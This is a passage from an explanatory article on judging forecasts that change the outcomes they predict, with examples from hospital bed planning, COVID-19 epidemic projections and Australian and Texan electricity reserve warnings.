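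Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that holding people out looks ethically tenuous, but argue that in many settings it is worse not to. A holdout set limits errors to the people in it, whereas every alternative they consider spreads errors across the whole population. They concede that this argument fails where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, and that a hospital in that position has to use a worse model. They think holdout sets are easier to accept where a missed case does little harm and ordinary practice catches most cases, as with tooth decay.

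The reply is convincing about totals, but it doesn't settle what the hospital owes the people held out. Unlike patients in the silent arm of a trial of a new alert, they go without a score that the hospital already trusts, and most of the benefit goes to later patients. The case for holding patients out is strongest when the score has visibly drifted, because they then give up little. It also depends on the hospital having no other way to learn the risk under usual care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues allow that detailed treatment records might be enough in simpler settings, and logged outages may supply some untreated patients.

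A hospital could protect the sickest patients in a holdout set by showing staff every alert above a very high threshold, as a trial can. The developers would then have to keep the old forecasts for patients above that threshold instead of refitting them.

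## Judging forecasts of hospital demand and bed shortages

Hospital managers act on forecasts too, postponing surgery or calling in staff when they expect to run short of beds. These forecasts are harder to check than early warning scores. Each patient gets a separate score, and an evaluator can usually find some patients for whom staff did not intervene. A forecast that a hospital will run out of beds on Monday concerns the whole hospital, and once managers respond, nobody can observe what would have happened that Monday if they hadn't. Managers may also respond in several ways at once, some of which leave no record.

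### A hospital with 120 beds

Suppose a hospital with 120 beds forecasts on Thursday that it will need 130 the following Monday. Managers postpone 15 planned admissions, and on Monday patients fill 117 beds. If the 15 postponed patients had come in, the hospital would have needed 132 beds, 2 more than forecast and 12 more than it had. Comparing the forecast with the beds filled makes it look 13 too high, and the three empty beds make the postponements look excessive.

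The 132 is an estimate that assumes all 15 patients would have come. If three of them would have cancelled anyway, the need was 129 and the forecast was 1 too high. Doctors may also have sent six patients home early to free beds. If all six would otherwise have stayed, and all 15 would have come, the need was 138. The forecast could therefore have been anywhere from 1 too high to 8 too low. The hospital cannot see some responses, such as a family doctor treating a patient at home after hearing that the wards are full.

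When every bed is full, the number of occupied beds is only a lower limit on the number needed, so an evaluator also has to count the people waiting for a bed. If the 15 postponed patients have their operations a week later, they add to the need for beds on that Monday, but anyone totalling demand over both weeks must count them only once.

None of these corrections is possible unless the hospital records, at the time:

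- The forecast as issued, and whether it assumed that all planned admissions would go ahead.
- Each postponed admission, with its original date, new date, expected length of stay and reason.
- Early discharges, diverted ambulances and refused transfers, with a doctor's estimate of how long each patient would have stayed.
- Beds opened or closed, and the number of people waiting for one.
- Whether managers would have done the same without the forecast.

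The last item bears on whether the forecast helped. Without the forecast, managers would have discovered the shortage by Monday morning and cancelled about 12 operations that day. With it, they postponed 15 operations at a few days' notice instead. That is probably better for most patients, though three of them waited unnecessarily, and no accuracy figure can show whether the forecast helped.

*Machine learning based forecast for the prediction of inpatient bed demand* lists what managers can do one to three days ahead: discharge less ill patients sooner, move or reschedule planned surgery, and require nurses to work overtime. Overtime lets a hospital staff more beds without changing how many patients need one, so days when managers only added staff are still a fair test of the demand forecast.

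An evaluator could also judge the forecast only on days when managers did nothing, but those are mostly quiet days, and the forecast matters most on busy ones. A hospital could hide the forecast from managers in randomly chosen weeks, as some trials do with alerts. Patients postponed in one week would add to demand in the next, so longer periods would work better.

### Bed forecasts in daily use

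Few published studies of bed forecasts report how staff used them, and fewer report whether using them helped. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented example, software at University College London Hospitals that emails bed planners four times a day with forecasts of admissions over the next four and eight hours. The software estimates each emergency department patient's probability of admission from the data recorded so far. It then combines these probabilities into a probability distribution for the number of admissions, allowing for how long admission usually takes and for patients who have yet to arrive.

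The team tested the method on records of 97 days between December 2019 and March 2020. Its forecasts of admissions in the eight hours from 4 p.m. were off by 4.0 on average (17%), compared with 6.5 (32%) for the usual six-week rolling average. For the pandemic period, the average errors were 4.2 (30%) and 4.9 (33%). Computer Weekly's *UCLH uses machine learning to cope with emergency beds demand* reports that staff use the tool to forecast needs across departments, including surgery and cancer care. King and colleagues assumed when designing it that better information would help the planners, but say its benefits are hard to separate from those of other changes at the hospital.

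Using this forecast live could have the unusual effect of making it look too low. A patient counts as admitted within eight hours only if a bed becomes free in that time, so if planners use the forecast to free beds sooner, more patients are admitted within the window than were forecast. The earlier step, which estimates how many of the patients now in the department will be admitted at all, is safer to monitor because planners have much less influence over that number.

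Forecasts can also come true because managers act on them. *A forecasting tool for a hospital to plan inbound transfers of COVID-19 patients* describes software at LHSC, a Canadian hospital group. Its projections usually matched occupancy over the following seven days. Staff used it to decide how many patients to accept from other regions, and they expanded planned activity when it showed spare beds. If managers take in patients until the beds are as full as planned, a close match between forecast and occupancy partly shows that they carried out the plan.

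Senior health leaders in North West London used simple forecasts of the number of beds occupied by Covid-positive patients. *Evaluation of a pragmatic approach to predicting COVID-19-positive hospital bed occupancy* (Lovett, 2025) reports that the forecasts' average error was 110% from December 2021 to 21 January 2022, after the Omicron variant emerged. A forecast can be off by more than 100% only if it is more than double the true figure, so some of these were far too high. Postponing surgery frees beds but does not reduce the number of Covid patients, so the hospitals' own response is unlikely to explain the error. Changes in public behaviour might explain some of it, but the likelier cause is that Omicron differed from earlier variants.

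*Forecasting ward-level bed requirements to aid pandemic resource planning* compared statistical forecasts with the capacity that staff had planned for Covid wards. Using the upper end of the forecast's 95% interval roughly doubled accuracy. However, planned capacity is not quite a forecast, because managers sensibly keep some beds spare.

Other researchers avoid the problem by simulating the hospital, which lets them replay the same days under different policies. *Prediction accuracy versus rescheduling flexibility in elective surgery management* (2025) adds errors of controlled size to predicted lengths of stay and tests how well different rescheduling strategies work despite them. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (2026) simulates a winter surge in which the hospital expands from 337 to 400 beds, five days late, and weighs patients' waits against idle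 beds. The results apply to a real hospital only if its managers behave like the simulated ones.

### The dispute over early COVID-19 forecasts

Epidemic forecasts raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because whole populations can respond to them. In June 2020, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, listed predictions that had badly overshot:

| Forecast | What they set against it |
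|---|---|
| New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care beds | 18,569 people in hospital with the virus and 4,908 in intensive care on 10 April |
| Tennessee would need about 15,500 hospital beds | The model's later projection of 1,232 |
| Reopening Georgia could result in over 23,000 deaths | 896 deaths in a month |
| The US would have about 3,000 deaths a day by 1 June | 731 deaths on 1 June |

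They argue that such errors did harm. Hospitals kept wards empty for patients who never came, people with heart attacks stayed away, and doctors delayed cancer treatment.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. For Tennessee, the second figure is another projection rather than an outcome. The Georgia press release, as quoted, did not say that the deaths would all come within a month. New York's 140,000 was the top of a range. In a blog post, *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that upper bounds will generally be too high, by definition. He also objects to treating the flawed model from the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) as typical of the field.

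The main reply was that the forecasts had changed what people did. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* notes that modellers got the highest death tolls by assuming no interventions, often as a worst case, and that a dire prediction can cause an extreme change in behaviour. Ioannidis and colleagues reject this defence. Their "worst nightmare" is that scientists will credit prolonged lockdowns with the whole gap between predictions and outcomes. They point out that evidence from the 1918 flu suggested such measures cut deaths by 10–20%, while some Covid models assumed a 25-fold reduction.

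### What the IHME model was projecting

Whether a forecast failed depends on what it assumed people would do. In early April 2020, the IHME model projected about 60,000 US deaths in the first wave, but 107,000 people had died by the end of May. Critics called the model far too optimistic, but Schroeder (2021) argues in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* that they misread it.

The model assumed that every state would impose strict distancing, including stay-at-home orders and closed schools, within seven days and keep it until 30 May, but much of the country never did. Schroeder therefore reads the 60,000 as a *conditional projection*, a statement of what will happen if people act as assumed. The IHME stated the assumption in the heading on the model's website and never argued that states would meet it. The method also fits this reading, because the researchers matched the US outbreak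 to the course of earlier outbreaks in places that had imposed strict measures.

Substantial evidence also supports reading the IHME model as a forecast. Its director, Christopher Murray, defended the model by saying "We were willing to make a forecast", and was surprised that most states had not acted as assumed. The model's documentation also used the language of forecasting and offered the figures to help hospitals prepare. Schroeder concedes this but thinks the model's explicit condition outweighs it.

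Schroeder argues that the death toll cannot refute the model and that, if the model was right, failing to impose the measures led to about 47,000 additional deaths by the end of May. Nothing in the US record can confirm that figure either. Schroeder offers only a rough check. Germany, with about a quarter of the US population and aggressive measures, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave. That scales to 36,000 in the US, so a US toll of 60,000 was at least possible.

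The kind of number needed depends on the decision. A governor deciding whether to order distancing needs one projection with the order and one without it, because an ordinary forecast includes a guess about what the governor will do. Someone buying ventilators needs a forecast of how many patients will come. In the 120-bed hospital, managers deciding whether to postpone surgery need the figure expected if it goes ahead, 130, while whoever sets Monday's nursing rota needs the figure after the postponements, 115.

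A commenter on Gelman's post suggested labelling each forecast by whether it assumes no policy change or accounts for likely changes. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, guidance written for US health departments, also separates forecasts from scenarios.

### An epidemic that responds to its own forecast

Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, built the public's reaction into a standard epidemic model. Let S be the share of people who can still catch the infection and I the share who have it. New infections occur at the rate αSI, where α is the contact rate, and infected people recover or die at the rate βI. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start and α stays fixed, the largest share infected at one time is

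1 − (β/α) × (1 + ln(α/β)).

If each infected person would at first infect 2.5 others, α/β is 2.5 and the forecast peak is 23% of the population. If people read the forecast and immediately cut their contacts by a fifth, α/β falls to 2 and the peak falls to 15%. The forecast then looks about 50% too high, although it was exactly right for the contact rate it assumed.

In Record and Pershing's version, people gradually adjust their contact rate towards a target, which falls as the danger rises. The researchers can vary the speed of this adjustment. The peak was about 8% lower than with no reaction when people reacted to the current number of infections, and about 12% lower when they reacted to a continually updated forecast of the peak. With the forecast, they also did not need to react as quickly. These percentages depend on the chosen settings, but the pattern persisted when the researchers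 changed them.

Record and Pershing then deliberately distorted the forecast, multiplying it by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. Overestimates lowered the peak further and gave people more time to react, while underestimates raised it. When people reacted very slowly, the error made little difference. Record and Pershing ask whether a forecaster should prefer a frightening forecast to an accurate one, and note that exaggeration may reduce trust later.

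The model makes exaggeration look better than it is, because it counts only the peak, which any response lowers. It leaves out the downsides of the response, which was Ioannidis and colleagues' main complaint. In the 120-bed hospital, habitually inflated forecasts would prevent every shortage by leading staff to postpone operations that the hospital had room for.

### Scoring the scenarios that came close to events

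The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, formed in December 2020, tried to make conditional projections testable. Its organisers fixed the assumptions in advance, usually as four scenarios that combined two possible levels for each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less contagious variant. Between four and nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each scenario for 12 to 52 weeks, and the hub combined their results. It released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022.

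Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored only the projections whose assumptions had come close to events. They dropped 79 of 400 weeks because a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated had become dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario or scenarios whose assumptions best matched the actual vaccination rates and variants. This left 31% of all scenario-week combinations.

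They measured error with the *weighted interval score*, which penalises a projection both for missing the outcome and for hedging with a very wide range. A relative error below 1 means that the hub did better:

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the hub's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
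| Hub's error relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Hub's error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Combining the models clearly helped, and the projections did better than assuming that nothing would change. As expected, they did worse than the four-week forecasts, which could use much more recent data. The hub was weakest at projecting increases, which matter most to hospitals. When cases, admissions or deaths were rising, its central projection showed a rise only 24% of the time.

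The scenarios closest to what happened did not always give the most accurate projections. Howerton and colleagues expected projections to score best in the weeks selected for their more realistic assumptions, and they did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections with less realistic assumptions did at least as well, so some of the hub's accuracy was probably luck.

The rule also leaves the warnings largely untested. Three early rounds included scenarios about distancing and similar measures, but the researchers lacked the data to tell which scenarios came closest to what people did. A check would have been most useful here, because distancing is how a population responds to a warning. The rule also never scores the projection for a course that officials decided against. The hub's work informed the 2022 decision to recommend updated boosters to a wide age range, and after that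 nobody could observe what would have happened that autumn without the recommendation.

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, explain why closeness is not enough. Write M(a) for a model's projection under assumption a, W(a) for what would really have happened under a, and W(r) for what did happen under the actual conditions r. Then

M(a) − W(r) = [M(a) − W(a)] + [W(a) − W(r)].

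The left side is the raw error, the first bracket is the model's own error, and the second is the effect of events departing from the assumption. For the 120-bed hospital, 130 − 117 = (130 − 132) + (132 − 117), so the raw error of 13 is −2 from the forecast plus 15 from the postponements. The two parts can also cancel, so a bad model can match events perfectly.

A simulation study tested three ways to estimate models' errors in an epidemic with 50 locations. The models had projected outcomes for vaccination rates of 30% and 50%, but the true rate lay between them. Scoring only the closest scenario gave biased estimates. Rerunning each model with the vaccination rate that occurred, and then estimating how its error varied with that rate, worked better. So did using the differences between locations to estimate what would have happened at 30% and 50%.

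Rerunning the model is straightforward for the hospital. With 15 fewer admissions, the forecast becomes 115 beds, again 2 below the 117 that were filled. This still assumes that each postponement freed one bed on Monday. Forecasters also have to avoid using anything they learned later, so Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing a simplified version of the model beforehand that can give a projection for any conditions.

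Estimating how a model's error varies with the vaccination rate assumes that a location's conditions are unrelated to the model's error there. Warnings can break this assumption because places with the worst outlook, including for reasons the model missed, tend to respond most strongly. Using differences between locations to estimate what would have happened depends instead on correctly modelling the link between vaccination and the outcome, and on knowing which other differences between the locations matter. Howerton and Lessler advise choosing the evaluation method while designing a set of scenarios, which also stops modellers from picking the most flattering method afterwards.

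### Testing the claim that "our warning worked"

When a predicted disaster does not happen, the forecaster can always say that the warning prevented it. Rejecting every such claim would dismiss warnings that worked, an error known as the preparedness paradox, but accepting them all would make it impossible to judge any alarming forecast wrong. Several kinds of evidence can show whether the warning prevented the disaster or the forecast was wrong.

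A response can explain why a forecast was too high only if the forecast described what would happen without that response. The IHME model assumed that distancing would continue, according to the institute's paper on it. Yet Ioannidis and colleagues show that the model's projections of 31 March for intensive care beds in New York were far too high. Distancing cannot explain the overestimate, because the projections already allowed for it.

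The response to a forecast also takes time to work. People who die of an infection today usually caught it weeks ago, so no forecast can change the next day's deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues found that models built on recent data failed to predict even next-day deaths. In Tennessee, the model's estimate of beds fell from 15,500 on a Friday to 1,232 by the following Monday. A weekend is too short for people to change their behaviour in response to the first figure and for that change to affect hospitals, so the revision must have come from new data or a change to the model.

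When people act on a warning and reduce demand, the forecast proves too high, so forecasts that prove too low need a different explanation. The IHME's intensive care projections were eventually too low in New York and New Jersey. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that when cases were growing in three large waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside forecasts' 95% intervals, although those forecasts looked only one to four weeks ahead. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. A reassuring forecast could prove too low by making people careless, but that would need evidence.

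The response must also have been large enough to explain the gap between forecast and outcome. In New York, the 18,569 people in hospital were 87% below the 140,000 beds that the state might have needed. A lockdown can plausibly make that much difference to an epidemic that was doubling every three days, since preventing three doublings cuts the total by seven eighths. This defence is much harder to make for Georgia, which reopened despite the warning. People may have stayed cautious voluntarily, but if the 23,000 deaths were expected within a month, their caution would have had to prevent 96% of them.

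The claim that forecasts missed because people acted on the warnings is therefore credible for some long-range projections that assumed no action, although nobody can verify how much of the gap between projected and actual demand it explains. It does not account for the failures of short-range forecasts.

A hospital that makes a forecast every day can go further than a country with one epidemic, because it can compare errors across days with different responses. Suppose one forecast is right on average about the need before any postponements, and another always runs 10 beds too high:

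| Admissions postponed | Raw error, sound forecast | Raw error, inflated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 too high |
| 5 | 5 too high | 15 too high |
| 15 | 15 too high | 25 too high |

Both errors grow with the number of postponements, so showing that misses were largest when managers did most does not show that a forecast was accurate. The inflated forecast can be detected on days without a response, when it is still 10 too high. A forecaster who exaggerates only when a shortage looms would pass this check, because managers usually respond on those days. To catch this, the evaluator needs busy days on which managers could do little, such as a holiday weekend with almost no planned surgery to postpone.

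## Judging forecasts of electricity shortfalls

Hospital managers can act on a bed forecast themselves, but the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in the country's eastern and southern states, owns no power stations, power lines or factories. When it forecasts a shortage, it has to publish the forecast and ask the companies that own them to respond. If enough of them respond, the shortage doesn't happen and the forecast looks wrong.

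### Three levels of warning

For every half-hour of the coming week, AEMO forecasts each state's reserve in megawatts (MW). The reserve is the supply available in the state, including what its neighbours could send, minus expected demand. New South Wales can use about 12,000 MW on a hot afternoon. When the reserve looks too thin, AEMO issues a "lack of reserve" notice at one of three levels, which AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) define:

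- Level 1: the reserve would not cover the two largest failures that AEMO considers credible, such as the loss of the two biggest generating units.
- Level 2: the reserve would not cover the largest such failure.
- Level 3: the reserve is zero or less, so AEMO expects to cut off some customers, which engineers call load shedding.

For the first 72 hours, AEMO also allows for errors in its own forecasts. It defines the error as the forecast reserve minus the actual reserve, so a positive error means there was less reserve than expected. A statistical model estimates the value that the error has a 95% chance of not exceeding, given the weather forecast, the time, the mix of fuels in use and other conditions. AEMO calls this value the *forecast uncertainty measure* and refits the model every quarter, typically to five years of data. The threshold for level 1 or 2 is the larger of the uncertainty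 measure and the size of the failures.

Suppose the largest unit supplies 700 MW, the uncertainty measure is 900 MW and the forecast reserve is 800 MW. The chance that the reserve will run out is above 5%, so AEMO issues a forecast level 2 notice. But AEMO declares an *actual* level 2 only if losing the largest unit would force it to cut customers off. If the reserve turns out to be 800 MW, there is no actual level 2, and the notice seems to have been a false alarm even though the forecast was exactly right and nobody responded to the notice.

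Refitting the uncertainty measure to past errors also resembles the naive updating of ward scores. Suppose AEMO forecasts a reserve of 500 MW for a hot evening, but only 100 MW would remain if nobody responded, an error of 400 MW. If generators respond with an extra 300 MW, AEMO records an error of only 100 MW, and the refitted measure understates the uncertainty in forecasts for hot evenings. AEMO's account of the method includes no adjustment for this. The measure may still be a fair guide to the reserve when generators respond normally, but it will be too small when they fail to respond.

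### From the notice to AEMO's own intervention

AEMO states in each notice that it is "seeking a market response". According to the *Rule Determination* by AEMC, the commission that makes the market's rules, generators may offer more power or consumers may reduce demand in response. Companies can also postpone maintenance on power stations and lines.

AEMO meanwhile works out the latest time it could still intervene. If the market has not covered the forecast shortfall by then, AEMO can direct generators to run or buy emergency reserves from outside the market, often from factories that agree to use less power. As a last resort, it can cut off power to customers. When the forecast reserve recovers, AEMO cancels the notice.

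### Nine days in New South Wales

On 19 November 2024, AEMO issued a forecast level 3 notice for New South Wales, projecting that 199 MW of demand would have to be cut at 5.30 p.m. on 26 November. Corbet (2024), in *Load shedding (LOR3) projected for NSW on 26 November 2024*, pointed to a forecast of little wind and the unplanned loss of a 760 MW unit while four other units were down for planned work.

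AEMO cancelled the level 3 forecast at 1 p.m. on Wednesday. The improvement was slight at best, because the accompanying level 2 notice forecast a reserve of 0 MW, which AEMO's guidelines count as level 3 (McArdle, 2024, *AEMO notes cancellation of forecast LOR3 for NSW on Tuesday 26th November*). By 5.10 p.m. AEMO had reissued the level 3 forecast, with a shortfall of 12 MW (McArdle, 2024, *It's back! Forecast LOR3 for NSW on Monday 26th November 2024*). AEMO had declared the same shortage twice because of changes that were tiny for a system of this size.

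WattClarity's *The forecasts for LORx in NSW on Tuesday 26th November 2024* (2024) traces how the shortfall forecast then eased in two steps on Thursday. Around midday, AEMO withdrew permission for planned work on a high-voltage line, and the shortfall forecast fell to level 2. Late that evening, the wind forecast for Tuesday rose by about 500 MW, and the shortfall forecast fell to level 1. On Tuesday, AEMO called reserves "manageable" in its *Media statement (11:30am)* (2024).

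Keeping the line open was a response to the shortage, but the extra wind was a correction to the forecast. If the later wind forecast was right and nothing else had changed, the extra 500 MW would have covered the original 199 MW shortfall without any response. The level 3 forecast was therefore probably too pessimistic. McArdle allows that other things may have changed too, so this judgement covers only the two largest known changes.

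The line's owner then asked to do the work from Wednesday 27 November, so the response to one day's forecast threatened to reduce the next day's reserve. AEMO had also forecast level 3 for that Wednesday. It downgraded the forecast on Monday, "largely due to the cancellation of transmission outages", according to its *Media statement (5pm)* (2024). On Wednesday morning level 3 returned, with a shortfall of 84 MW.

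This time AEMO intervened, according to its *Reliability and Emergency Reserve Trader (RERT) Quarterly Report Q4 2024* (2025). It contracted 605 MW of emergency reserves, about half from one aluminium smelter, and cancelled the level 3 forecast at 11.30 a.m. It paid providers of 184 MW to get ready. At 3.30 p.m. the state entered an actual level 2, with 412 MW in reserve against the 685 MW required, and AEMO called on one provider to cut 65 MW for an hour. It also directed battery operators to hold charge, and WattClarity's *A chronological record of events in NSW on Wednesday 27th November 2024* adds that the state government reduced its agencies' demand. Level 2 ended at 4.45 p.m., and nobody had lost power through load shedding.

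Demand peaked lower than AEMO had expected. AEMO attributes this to a change in the weather, the emergency reserves and other cuts in use, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

The emergency reserves cost A$3.55 million, or A$56,359 for each megawatt-hour delivered. That is more than the A$49,380 at which AEMO values a megawatt-hour of reliable supply in the state. But most of the money paid for reserves that were kept on standby and not needed, so the cost per megawatt-hour delivered is a poor measure of whether they were worth buying. AEMO also put the cost of avoided load shedding at zero, since none occurred or was avoided. It estimated that the failure of the largest unit would have put at least A$13.5 million of demand at risk. On those figures, reserves that covered the whole gap would have been worth buying only if the chance of needing them was about 26% or more. Whether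 it was that high depends on what AEMO could know that morning, regardless of what happened in the evening.

### What the yearly counts can show

The electricity rules require AEMO to report on these notices every quarter, and AEMO's *NEM Lack of Reserve Framework Quarterly Reports* run from 2018 to the quarter ending in June 2026. The Reliability Panel, a body of industry and consumer representatives, draws on them in AEMC's *The National Electricity Market Reliability & Security Report FY2025* (2026):

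| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast notices per quarter | 49 | 60 |
| Actual notices per quarter | 12 | 15 |
| Share of notices set by the uncertainty measure | 32% | 22% |

New South Wales had 116 forecast and 42 actual notices in the year to June 2025, more than any other state. No state had an actual level 3 notice.

In both years there was about one actual notice for every four forecast notices. This ratio is not a positive predictive value of 25%, because some forecast notices are based on the uncertainty measure, which is not used for actual notices. Also, if the count includes repeat declarations, the evening of 26 November contributed at least two.

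The Panel attributes the gap to the market responding to the forecasts "as it should". It doesn't estimate how many of the forecast shortages would have happened without a response, so its figures can't separate market response from forecast error. The report also shows that demand forecasts became less accurate in every state that year, and wind forecasts in three, which could have produced more false alarms. However, actual notices rose in the same proportion as forecast ones, which fits a year of tighter supply at least as well as it fits worse forecasting.

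A notice that AEMO withdraws can also have been right. In Queensland on 22 January 2024, AEMO forecast level 2 for the evening and downgraded it to level 1 at 4 p.m. Cloud then cut the output of rooftop solar panels, and demand ran up to 750 MW above the forecast made an hour ahead, according to WattClarity's *A case study into reserve uncertainty during peak demand events*. By 6.30 p.m. only 425 MW of spare generation remained, less than the 631 MW AEMO had earlier said it needed. AEMO had not begun to negotiate for emergency reserves. Someone who read only the list of notices would think the downgrade meant that reserves had recovered.

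JEC (2026), an Australian consumer advocate, told AEMO in May 2026 that poor forecasts can lead to unnecessary declarations and substantial costs for consumers. JEC asked for regular reviews to remove systematic bias, and for settings as close to "risk-neutral" as possible. Where the uncertainty measure sets the threshold, AEMO issues a notice once the chance of running out passes 5%. That makes sense if a missed shortage costs 19 times as much as an unnecessary notice. A risk-neutral setting would use the real ratio of costs, which could be higher or lower than 19, so it might not reduce the number of notices. AEMO activated emergency reserves only once in the year to June 2025, so most notices added little to consumers' costs through reserves, though postponing maintenance needlessly also costs money.

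### Customers who dodge the peak in Texas

Electricity customers in Texas respond to forecasts in order to lower their own bills. The state's grid operator charges large customers for transmission lines according to their use in four intervals, when demand across the whole system peaks in June, July, August and September. Customers learn which intervals counted only after each month ends, so they follow forecasts and cut their use whenever a peak looks likely. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, write a customer's charge for one peak as

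C × x(t\*) / S(t\*),

where C is the total cost to share out, x is the customer's use, S is the whole system's demand and t\* is the interval in which S is highest. Because S includes the customers' own use, their attempts to avoid t\* can change when it falls.

In Australia a good response can prevent a shortage, but every month in Texas has a peak interval, so a response there can only lower the peak or move it. Suppose fixed demand is 78,000 MW at 5 p.m. and 76,000 MW at 6 p.m., and flexible customers can use another 5,000 MW in either hour. If a forecaster names 5 p.m. as the peak and everyone believes it, the flexible customers all run at 6 p.m., when demand reaches 81,000 MW. If the forecaster names 6 p.m., they all run at 5 p.m., when demand reaches 83,000 MW. Either forecast is wrong if everyone believes it, and the flexible customers pay the charge they were trying to avoid. The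 lowest possible peak is 79,500 MW, which requires them to use 1,500 MW at 5 p.m. and 3,500 MW at 6 p.m.

Zhang and colleagues simulated customers shifting their electricity use, using data from the day of the 2023 peak and 5,000 MW of flexible demand. When customers reacted to one another's latest choices, the peak fell by 2.15% on average, but it rose by 1.08% in the worst case, when customers had little spare capacity to shift their use. When they reacted to the average of one another's past choices, the peak fell by 5.53% on average, because fewer of them shifted their use to the same hours.

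They also compared two forecasters, each ranking the eight most likely peak intervals. The first ranked them by demand before any response. Customers who followed it lowered the original peak but created new ones nearby. The second ranked them by the demand expected if everyone followed the first. The peak fell most when some customers followed one forecaster and some followed the other. The second forecast assumes that everyone follows the first, so it can also become wrong if everyone switches to it.

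The simulation starts from recorded demand, which past charges had already affected. Zhang and colleagues assume that the effect was minor, but they also report that most of the state's large flexible customers were already responding to such signals. If those customers had cut 2,000 MW at the recorded peak, the peak without any response would have been 2,000 MW higher than the one in the simulation. To correct for this, the researchers would need a record of how much customers cut and when.

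### Rebuilding the shortfall that did not happen

An hour-by-hour log of offers, withdrawals and demand cuts allows the same correction as adding postponed patients back at the 120-bed hospital. Suppose AEMO forecasts a shortfall of 200 MW, and the log shows these changes before the evening in question:

| | Reserve, MW |
|---|---|
| Forecast in the notice | −200 |
| Generating unit returns early from maintenance | +300 |
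| Owner postpones work on a power line | +200 |
| Factory cuts its use | +100 |
| Wind is stronger than forecast | +400 |
| Owner withdraws a unit that has broken down | −300 |
| Reserve on the evening | 500 |

The companies chose the early return, the postponement and the factory's cut because of the notice, and together these added 600 MW to the reserve. Without them, the reserve would have been 500 − 600 = −100 MW, a real shortfall, so the forecast was too pessimistic by 100 MW, not 700 MW.

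The result depends on why each change happened. If the generating unit was due back anyway, the rebuilt reserve is 200 MW and there would have been no shortfall. The log therefore needs to record each company's plans from before the notice and its reason for every later change. Even if companies give their reasons honestly, the notice's effect is hard to isolate, because high prices would have drawn out some extra supply without it. Subtracting all 600 MW gives the reserve if nobody had responded to anything, so it overstates the effect of the notice.

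Simple subtraction also assumes that each extra megawatt could reach the customers who needed it, but congested power lines can prevent that. AEMO already uses a better method to set prices when it intervenes. It reruns its model of the market as if it had not used the emergency reserves. For the hour of the intervention on 27 November, power stations generated 128 MWh less in the real run than in the rerun, about twice the 65 MWh that AEMO had told the reserve provider to cut. Either the provider cut more than AEMO asked or the two runs differed in some other way, so an evaluator should check a rerun as well.

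Demand cuts are the hardest entries to measure. A factory's cut is the difference between what it used and an estimate of what it would have used otherwise, and the factory may catch up later and deepen a shortage that evening. Other cuts may not appear in AEMO's log. In Queensland, a local programme turned down air conditioners by up to 280 MW, and faults cut off more than 40,000 properties but did not count as load shedding. Leaving these out would make the rebuilt shortfall too small.

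A log kept for several years would cover hundreds of notices, enough to show whether the rebuilt errors tend to be in one direction. JEC's review of bias could then compare each forecast with the rebuilt reserve, and AEMO could test whether refitting the uncertainty measure to those errors would make it larger on hot evenings.
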